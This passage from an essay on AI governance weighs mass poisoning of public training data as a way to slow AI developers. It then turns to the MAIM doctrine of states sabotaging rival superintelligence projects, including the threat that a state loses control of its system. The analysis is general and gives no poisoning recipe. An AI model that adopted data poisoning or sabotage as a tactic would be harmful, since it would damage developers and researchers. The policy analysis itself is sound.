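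The burden would also fall unevenly on developers. A developer who cares about safety may trace each source, delay a launch to investigate an odd result, or retrain a model that might be corrupt. A careless competitor can skip these steps and release first. Large companies can afford private data and extra checks, while academic researchers often have only the public archives.

If the poison makes the careless company's model fail visibly in use, it could drive the company's customers away, as a supporter might argue. But if the failures are rare or hidden, customers won't notice them in time, and the careful developer will have fallen behind for nothing.

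### Sabotage between states

Governments might also try to hold back AI by sabotage, and some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it, which threatens its rivals, or loses control, which threatens everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage may deter the state from starting it.

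The means of attack range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missiles. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the main trigger is a project in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. States would start with mild sabotage and escalate if the project continued, while negotiating over limits and inspections. Critics object that a state loses its project whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats aimed at the riskiest methods can push a state towards safer ones, and that protecting a project from attack takes money away from research.

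MAIM and mass poisoning both rely on making AI projects fail, but a threat can deter a developer only if the developer can avoid the damage by stopping. States can in principle promise to spare a developer who stops, and keep that promise. A loose collection of poisoners can't, because any member can go on posting poisoned pages after the others have agreed to stop, and the pages already in the archives affect cautious and reckless developers alike. States can also target a single data centre, which would spare uninvolved researchers.

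Under MAIM, a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, though Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence creates this risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security and AI-assisted surveillance could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical, and that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.
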